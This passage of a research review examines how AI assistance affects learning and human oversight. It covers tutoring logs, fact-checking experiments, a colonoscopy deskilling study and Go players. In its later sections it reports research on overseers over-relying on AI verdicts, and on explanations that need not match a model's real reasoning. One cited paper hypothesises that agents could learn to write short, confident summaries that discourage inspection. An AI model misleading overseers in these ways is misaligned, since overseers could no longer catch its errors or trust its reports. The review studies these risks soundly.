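*The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) contains logs of students using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for programming assignments in a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Of the 295 students in the course, 203 agreed to take part. The assistant had no instructions about teaching, only "You are a helpful assistant."

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, used a language model to classify 14,637 of its replies by how much of the work they did:

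| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach that the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Gave a hint | 0.3% |
| Prompted the student to think or try | 2.0% |
| Gave little or no help | 2.2% |

The real share of complete solutions was probably higher. The researchers checked 300 replies by hand and found that the classifier had labelled 57 complete solutions as explanations, but only nine explanations as complete solutions.

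Kobler and colleagues' unrestricted conversations came from the same course, and in nearly all of them students were mainly seeking answers, so these replies don't show that the assistant was forcing solutions on students. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, but a larger model behaved in much the same way in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025). In early testing, a mathematics chatbot running on GPT-4o often gave answers directly, until its designers instructed it to ask guiding questions. Students who kept asking could still get the answer.

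A hint is not always better than an answer. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up, treats both extremes as failures. "Answer dumping" means giving the full solution before the student has tried, when the chatbot is supposed to guide. "Over-scaffolding" means continuing to ask guiding questions when the student is clearly stuck or only needs a fact, such as a definition they could look up. In some cases, GPT-4o-mini was probably right to reply directly.

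What students asked for next varied with the assistant's reply. After a complete solution, students most often asked it to write something else (30% of the time). After an explanation, they most often asked about a concept (41%). Explanations may encourage curiosity, or curious students may ask questions that lead to explanations.

The amount of help had no clear connection with students' scores in exams taken without AI. Lee and colleagues first predicted those scores from students' earlier marks and the kinds of messages they sent. Adding the average amount of help in the replies explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation, which could be chance. This is weak evidence that direct help is harmless, because nearly every student received a great deal of it. To detect an effect, the researchers would have needed more students who mostly got hints.

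### When users bring their own reasoning

People often bring partial reasoning to an assistant. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) classified about 142,000 messages that cybersecurity students sent to an AI tutor. In 34.7% of them, students asked the tutor to check their assumptions and fix problems. In 21.8%, they described how they saw the state of the problem, and in 13.3% they were stuck and wanted direction. The tutor usually resisted requests for complete solutions, which may have encouraged students to offer more of their own thinking.

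Lee and colleagues scored an ordinary assistant's replies in the Massachusetts logs from 0 for little or no help to 4 for a complete solution. Replies averaged 3.34 when students asked the assistant to verify something. They averaged 3.53 when students only supplied context, which is higher than for questions about concepts. Even students who didn't ask for a solution therefore tended to get an explanation or more. Some of the context probably followed up on an earlier request for code, so not all of this help was unprompted.

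An assistant can also make mistakes when it builds on a user's attempt. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a student in a course on mathematical proof who showed a chatbot an attempted solution. The chatbot misdiagnosed the mistake and drew the student's attention away from the real one. Students who used the chatbot more did worse in the exam, but they may have used it more because they were finding the course hard.

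The opposite can happen if the user is wrong and the assistant gives way. Deng and colleagues also had simulated clients ask 18 models for financial advice, and compared conversations that began with the same reply from the assistant. An expert's marking scheme gave credit for the recommendation in that reply. The assistants later lost 15% of this credit when clients questioned the answer or disagreed with it on instinct, compared with 6% when clients only wanted something like plain language or a quick decision. Inconsistent marking could account for about 5%, so clients who didn't challenge the answer had little effect. If real users have the same influence, a shop owner who insists that the checkout page caused a fall in sales could talk an assistant out of a correct suggestion to look at advertising.

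## Evidence from longer use

Liu and colleagues measured the loss minutes after taking an assistant away. It might disappear by the next morning, or it might grow with each use and lead to deskilling. Most longer studies can't show which happens, because they lack repeated unaided tests, a comparison group without the assistant, or both.

Most of these studies also concern tools that give answers. Two come closer to elaboration. One looked at a chatbot that discussed people's own judgements of the news, and the other looked at Go players who used software to explore their own moves.

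### A month of discussing the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people who discuss news with a chatbot get better at spotting fake news by themselves. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain and analysed the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions took place at the start of the study, after two weeks and after four weeks, and each had three steps:

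1. People judged four news items alone. Each item was a headline with a picture, and two of the four were fabricated.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for up to nine exchanges per item, and then judged them again.
3. They judged four new items alone.

The chatbot responded to people's reasons and presented evidence from a web search. If someone had judged an item correctly, it supported their judgement, which is a kind of elaboration. If they were wrong, it tried to persuade them of the right answer. Either way, it usually made the verdict clear.

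The conversations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But when people judged new items on their own immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all the decline was on fabricated items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

The first step of each session is a better measure of lasting ability, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. Accuracy on this step was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the start, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent or tired during a session and partly recovered before the next one, but the study can't rule out a lasting loss as large as the one it found straight after the conversations. Neither measure suggests that people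 learned to spot fake news from the chatbot.

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group that judged news for a month without AI. By the third session, people may have become bored and paid less attention, especially near the end. The researchers also spread 49 news items across the sessions, so the later items may have been harder. A control group judging the same items on the same dates would have revealed either problem.

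### Telling and asking in the news conversations

Rani and colleagues used a language model to classify what the chatbot did in each conversation, then compared this with people's accuracy on fabricated items. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions did slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new items afterwards (0.29). People whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start were less accurate on items they judged before the conversations (−0.31).

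MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary of the study, says that people tended to do worse alone later when the chatbot gave the answer immediately. But the chatbot tried to change people's minds only when their first judgement was wrong, so people who were bad at spotting fake news may have received more direct answers. The pattern could therefore appear even if the conversations had no effect on people's ability.

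People whose chatbot asked how confident they were did worse on new items afterwards (−0.42). The question may have made them doubt sound judgements without showing them how to check those judgements. For the shop owner, "what else changed that month?" is probably a more useful question than "how sure are you?" because it suggests where to look.

These correlations come from only about 48 observations. The researchers started with 21 kinds of conversational move and three measures of accuracy, so a few correlations would probably look significant by chance. The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). To show that guiding questions help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks them or one that gives answers.

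Participants' own accounts are also inconclusive. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 people as "progressive learners", who began as sceptics and came to believe that the AI was teaching them, but the group as a whole had not improved. The categories are also rather loose, because the paper quotes the same participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

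### Eleven quarters of college mathematics

Rismanchian and colleagues followed a much larger population for much longer, taking their data on study time from 3.2 million records of students learning mathematics on ALEKS between 2015 and 2025. Besides the 27% fall among college students, they found that high-school students' time on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 9% among middle-school students and did not detectably change among fifth-graders.

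This pattern makes sense if AI caused the change, because older students do more of their work unsupervised. The change also didn't continue an older trend, since before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems.

To check whether students were using AI, the researchers examined a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it in a supervised test centre and others take it unsupervised. The table shows how results on word problems changed relative to those on graph problems over the eleven quarters.

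| Measure | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No detectable change | 12% less |
| Odds of a correct answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |

Unsupervised students became faster and more accurate on exactly the problems they could paste into a chatbot, which is hard to explain unless many of them were using AI during the test. The evidence about learning comes from the supervised students, who had to answer without AI.

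Although the study had millions of records, that evidence comes from only 6,698 supervised answers. ALEKS normally chooses questions to suit each student, which would distort a comparison over time, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that it assigned at random. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, 25% lower odds would mean that about 53% did, but the confidence interval runs from about 46% to just under 60%.

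Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use is likely to explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. But two separate causes could have produced the same pattern. Using AI during an unsupervised test would raise scores whatever students had learned, while something else could have lowered supervised scores on word problems. For example, pandemic school closures might have made students weaker readers, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The researchers found no difference in trends before ChatGPT, but their data on these answers begin only in 2020.

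The records also can't show whether the students who pasted homework into a chatbot were the ones who later gave wrong answers on a test, because the study-time and test data come from different groups. The researchers followed problems over the years rather than individual students, so the widening gap may mean that more students were using AI each quarter, not that each student's loss was growing. These students were also still learning the material, so their lower scores are not evidence of deskilling.

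### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who were already skilled at colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The tool gives answers rather than building on anything the doctor has said or thought.

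The clinics switched the tool on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

| Period | AI tool | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
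|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Not available | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors who miss an adenoma can't remove it, so a real fall of this size would be serious. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors.

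But AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI.

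The patients may also have differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for differences in how likely patients were to have adenomas.

The last row of the table gives some support to these explanations. Most randomised trials find that such tools help doctors find more adenomas, yet these doctors found fewer with the tool than they had without it a few months earlier. We would expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own detection may instead have fallen so far that the tool only partly made up for it. They add that trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have been using it on other days. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also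 be due to chance.

Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they were highest at the start. Regression could explain why the best performers fell most, but it would explain the overall fall only if the first three months had been unusually good for the whole group. Data from comparable clinics that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

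Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter published under the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) write that a doctor who expects the tool to point out growths may spend less time scanning for them and more time making sure that the whole bowel lining is visible. A changed habit would serve patients as badly as a lost skill when the tool is off, but a reminder might be enough to reverse the habit, whereas regaining the skill would take practice.

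Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets work by Okumura and colleagues as a sign of lasting improvement. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, call their own study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

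### Go players who improved

The best long-run evidence that people can learn from AI comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made in matches between 2014 and early 2020. Players may not consult a program during a match, so these moves measure unaided performance.

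To judge each move, the researchers used Leela Zero, a program that plays better than any human. They calculated

gap = W(program's move) − W(player's move)

where W is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the program's choice would leave a player with a 54% chance and the player's own choice leaves 51%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points, and a smaller gap means a better move.

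The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. It began to shrink noticeably after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available and developers built study tools around it. Shin and colleagues think this is because AlphaGo had given players only its moves, and the players argued about the reasons for them. With the new tools, a player could see several good moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how the game might continue. They could also try their own move and see how the program would respond.

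South Korea's mandatory military service for men gave the study a rough comparison group. Players who were in the army when the programs appeared had little chance to study with them, and their moves did not improve. Once the programs were available, other players improved by 0.28 points per move relative to these men. Military service alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no detectable decline in move quality.

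The researchers did not assign the tools at random, and players may have needed the 19 months to digest AlphaGo's ideas. The improvement was also limited to roughly the first 50 moves of a game. Opening positions recur from match to match, so players can memorise good replies, whereas later positions are more often new. The players may therefore have learned better openings without getting better at working out what to do in unfamiliar positions. Similarly, a shop owner could learn from an assistant that delivery charges put off buyers, yet be no better at investigating the next fall in sales.

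Still, the Go players did improve, and differences between their circumstances and the other groups' probably helped. They had a strong reason to learn because they would have to play without the program, with their income and reputation at stake. They could also choose a move before consulting the program, whereas the Polish doctors' tool marked growths while the doctors were still looking. To benefit from the program's answers in a match, the players had to understand or memorise them, but the students on ALEKS could hand in a chatbot's answer and move on.

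The Go tools are also the closest of these examples to an assistant that elaborates a user's reasoning, because they could continue the game from a player's own move. But they could also score that move quite reliably. An assistant that extends the shop owner's theory about the checkout page has no such score, so it may develop a bad idea as fluently as a good one.

### Why surveys can't show which came first

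Surveys often report that people who use AI more think less critically. Michael Gerlich found this in a 2025 study of 666 people in Britain. That year, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 students in science and technology subjects at five North American universities. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection, critical thinking and desire to understand why things work. The association with reflection was especially strong.

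These surveys cover AI use in general, so they can't separate the effects of elaboration from those of giving answers. More importantly, the same results could appear if AI had no effect on thinking. Suppose half of a class has never much enjoyed working things out. Those students will probably use AI more because it saves them effort they dislike, and they will also report less reflection. A survey would then show less reflection among heavy users, even if AI hadn't changed how any student thinks.

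Choudhuri and colleagues used a statistical model in which trusting AI leads people to use it, and using it leads them to think less. But they based that order on theory, and data collected at one time can't confirm it. They acknowledge that they found associations rather than causes.

Self-reports are another problem, because people may not know how carefully they think or may not want to admit how they use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. Students who think carefully may also rate themselves more harshly when asked how often they question their assumptions. A survey that followed the same students from before they began using AI could at least show whether any decline in reflection came before or after their AI use increased.

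## Experiments on people who must check a model's work

Many people now have to judge whether an AI system has done a task well, rather than do the task well themselves as students and Go players must. A chatbot's developer may pay people to rate its answers. A programmer may have to approve changes to a database before an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, makes them. If AI assistance makes these people think less, they may approve mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

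The argument for this worry has three premises:

1. AI systems make errors without flagging them, and people are responsible for catching those errors.
2. To catch an unflagged error, a person has to reach a judgement of their own instead of borrowing the system's.
3. People who read an AI system's finished reasoning become less likely to reach a judgement of their own.

If all three are true, people will get worse at catching an AI system's errors as the system supplies more of the reasoning.

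Reading an AI system's reasoning could weaken a person's judgement immediately, through over-reliance, or slowly, through lost skill. Changing what the assistant displays could end over-reliance within a day, but it would not restore a lost skill.

The main experiments on oversight compare people with and without an assistant's help on the same items, which is one way to test for over-reliance. The assistants mostly give answers, often with reasons, and none of them extends an argument that the overseer has begun.

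### Fact-checkers with different amounts of help

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested amplified oversight on a job that AI developers already need people to do, checking whether a chatbot's statements are true. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written for real users. Trained fact-checkers had already decided whether each sentence was accurate. The raters in the experiments did not have this training and came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

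The researchers also built an AI checker, which worked in five steps. Given a sentence that called strawberries a good source of vitamin C, for example, it would do the following:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web.
3. Pick out quotations, such as one giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another giving the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg.
4. Explain what the quotations show about each claim.
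5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The checker did this 50 times for each sentence, and the researchers used its most common verdict. They measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict, so a confidence of 55% means the runs were almost evenly split.

The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while raters working alone were correct 75.1% of the time. Several raters judged each sentence, and their majority vote was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority vote was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

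Accuracy was 89.3% when the raters' vote was used for those 280 sentences and the checker's verdict for the rest. The improvement over the checker alone is small because the raters added about 11 percentage points on only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

Jain and colleagues then divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the checker's output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right about the 280 low-confidence sentences.

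| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row, but the researchers confirmed in their own analysis that these raters did clearly worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Raters given only quotations did better than unaided raters when the checker was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

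Someone who reads only the two quotations about strawberries still has to compare 58.8 with 40 and decide whether strawberries are a good source. The reasoning and verdict supply that comparison and conclusion. Similarly, in Roelle and colleagues' chemistry lessons, some students read each conclusion and others had to work it out, although the researchers here measured immediate accuracy, not learning. The quotations could also help when the verdict was wrong, because the checker sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

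A verdict seems to mislead raters most when something else supports it. Raters over-relied on the verdict when they saw it with the reasoning or with only a confidence score. Raters who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, also did somewhat worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong, but those differences could be due to chance.

Raters over-relied on the checker despite warnings and a financial incentive. The instructions included repeated warnings that the checker's output might be misleading. In a further test, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the checker got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Every form of help made raters slower, so those with help were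 not simply rushing.

The experiment is better evidence about when each form of help does harm than about which is best overall. People who saw only quotations were more accurate than people who also saw reasoning and verdicts (73.3% against 69.8%), but the difference was not statistically reliable. Quotations were the only one of nine forms of help that clearly beat no help, and with nine comparisons, one may appear to work by chance. When the researchers tested quotations again with 264 people, individual accuracy was 75.1%. Combining those people's votes with the checker's confident verdicts raised accuracy to 91.3%, the best result in the study. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

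### When the checkers had practised

Jain and colleagues ran a third round with the same pool of raters, many of whom now had more experience. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first round. They judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the second round. This gain of about 7 points was slightly more than less experienced raters had gained from the quotations.

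Quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The fullest form of help, which included quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, in which worked examples help beginners but not experts. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore conclude that it helps, and then give it to experienced raters whose accuracy it lowers.

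Practice may not explain the whole improvement, since better raters may have been more likely to come back, and some had done similar work for other teams. Still, these raters did not get worse at the job while AI was helping some of them. That is mildly reassuring about lost skill, but the study doesn't separate raters who had practised with the checker from those who had practised alone, and the first group might have improved less.

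### Harder and more varied tasks

Fact-checking suits this kind of teamwork because the AI checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong. A follow-up from May 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), found much smaller benefits on a wider range of tasks. Its questions came from nine existing tests, including ones on graduate-level science, reading long stories and spotting deception. The study compared more than 420 people from Prolific with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

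On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority vote 49.9%. The best way of combining the two scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method for choosing whom to believe would have scored nearly 78%. But those questions were hard to identify. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, including on one test where people's majority vote was slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%). This is a serious problem for oversight because deception by an AI system is one of the things overseers most need to detect.

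Xu and colleagues then tried two forms of help on the 122 questions where the AI had been least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

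The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but the help did not make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, since those with help did no worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The help also did not enable people to catch those mistakes, which is disappointing for oversight.

In the other form of help, the AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones and gave people those where its confidence was lowest. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the long stories but made no difference on the deception tests. For instance, when the question was whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about the gardening advice, so nothing prompted people to consider the suspicious behavior. Each of these results comes from very few questions, but the failure resembles the one in the checkout case, where the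 assistant developed the owner's theory about the page in detail and left out every cause outside it.

### Research that strengthened a wrong belief

Overseers might do better if they had more time and could look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias* (2025) with 106 UK freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In one, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry."

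For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer and argument from OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the researchers had told participants that it was usually but not always right. Next, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, then gave their final probabilities.

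Participants' final answers were right about 74% of the time, roughly as often as the AI's. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This happened even among participants who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Everyone had recorded a first guess before seeing any advice, but this was not enough to prevent the added confidence in wrong answers.

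Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the AI's argument, even if the claim did not settle the question. If so, elaboration could make errors harder to catch, because a longer argument gives a careful person more true statements to confirm. The shop owner could confirm that the new page asks buyers to open an account and that the delivery charge appears only on the last screen. The owner would then feel surer of the conclusion, although neither fact shows why sales fell.

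Another explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong were misleading, and that anyone researching them would have drifted towards the wrong answer. Ruling this out would require knowing whether people who never saw the AI's answer drifted in the same way. The study did include ten people who worked without AI, and they were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. But their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Perhaps the AI's answers pulled everyone's scores towards 75%, which helped the weakest participants and held back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure.

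Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not help, and in the first wave of the study, people who had it did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful. An assistant that asks questions leaves more of the reasoning to the person, but the person can still waste time on unhelpful questions.

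In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question a chatbot directly. Each person answered four questions, and the chatbot's initial answer was wrong on one of them. People got 71% right after the conversation, compared with 75% for the chatbot's initial answers, so they would have done better to accept those answers every time.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. Overseers need this kind of independent judgement, but looking for contradictions would help them less with a more capable system that was wrong in a consistent way.

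Half of the 192 participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they were more accurate when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. A similar arrangement did not help DeepMind's raters, perhaps because they had to read twice as much text as any other group and some of them ignored it.

Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a model's explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. An overseer who finds no fault with the explanation may therefore still miss the reason for a bad decision.

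### Accepting wrong answers to puzzles

The fact-checkers and freelancers knew their job was to judge the AI's output. People who use an assistant for their own purposes may be less careful. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which they say the person keeps thinking about the task.

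The experiments used seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could ask ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

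| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

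The experiment shows over-reliance, but surrender is harder to establish. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied the chatbot without thinking. To tell them apart, researchers would need a record of how people reasoned.

People who had the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65% on average), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident. Confidence matters for oversight because a person who is unsure can ask a colleague. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns a reward.

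Time pressure does not seem to be the main cause of over-reliance. In a second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but consulted the chatbot about as often as people with unlimited time and accepted about as many of its wrong answers.

In a third experiment, some people earned money for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without the payments and feedback. This suggests that people can become more critical when they have a reason to and can see their mistakes.

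However, the incentives also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. With incentives, people solved 64.2% unaided and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a difference of about 19 points. Without incentives, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a difference of about 12. The unaided figures are rough because they come from only one puzzle per person, but they provide no evidence that incentives reduced the harm of a wrong answer compared with working alone. Overseers of real AI systems also rarely learn straight away whether they were right, because that would require someone to already have a reliable way to check the system.

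### Whether overseeing AI wears down the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people become less able to judge a model's work as they oversee it. Such a decline is different from relying too much on an assistant, since people who do that may still be able to judge well without it. The paper is mainly about agents that carry out long tasks and ask a person for permission along the way.

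An agent may produce plans, searches and file changes faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly ask for approval. Most requests are harmless, so the overseer begins to approve them with little thought. The agent also does work the overseer used to do, so the overseer gets less practice and loses track of the details. When the agent makes a serious mistake, the overseer is poorly prepared to notice it or take over. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in a 1983 article on industrial automation. Operators are there to deal with the machine's rare failures, but the more reliable the machine is, the less practice they get.

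Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse, because developers use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired overseers approve whatever is short and confident, developers may end up training agents to write short, confident summaries that discourage closer inspection. Overseers would then see less of what they need to judge, and their approvals would become even less informative.

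This is a position paper, and the evidence is stronger for some steps of its argument than for others. Its claim that people accept wrong suggestions too readily fits the experiments above. Its case for lasting damage relies partly on developers' accounts of losing concentration and on Kosmyna and colleagues' small study of brain activity during essay writing, which did not involve overseers. The loop it proposes between tired overseers and training is a hypothesis.

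Evidence from other settings is suggestive at best. Programmers who learned a new library with an assistant were worst at debugging, a skill people need to oversee code, but they had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one. The colonoscopy study found that doctors detected fewer growths when the AI tool was off, but other changes at the clinics could explain the drop.

None of these experiments followed overseers for long enough to measure lost skill. It isn't obvious what such a study would find, because overseeing can itself be practice. A rater who judges hundreds of sentences may become better at judging them, as DeepMind's raters seem to have done, but someone who approves hundreds of outputs without checking them gets no practice at judging. Programmers who only review an agent's code may stay good at reviewing for a while but gradually forget how to write code, and their reviewing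 may then get worse too if it depends on that skill.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning overseers to spend a year seeing either an AI's full reasoning and verdicts or only evidence. Every few months, they would all look for planted errors without AI help. If the people who saw full reasoning caught fewer and fewer errors in these tests while the others did not, the full-reasoning group would have lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues already suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether its overseer is still paying attention.

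One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and someone has to follow its long plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are improving. Both replies are plausible, but the DeepMind raters' improvement shows that people can get better at judging AI output with practice, at least when it is a single sentence.

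### If the AI is the better judge

Over-reliance may not matter much if the AI is right more often than the person. Several of the experiments support this objection. Recchia and colleagues' participants would have scored higher by agreeing with everything the chatbot said. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%, because its right answers helped people more than its wrong answers hurt them. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better judge can be the best choice.

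Some simple algebra shows how hard it is for an overseer to improve on a good system. Suppose that the system gives the right answer to a share *a* of yes-or-no questions. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also mistakenly overturns a share *f* of its right ones. Together they are right on a share

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

of the questions. This is better than the system alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

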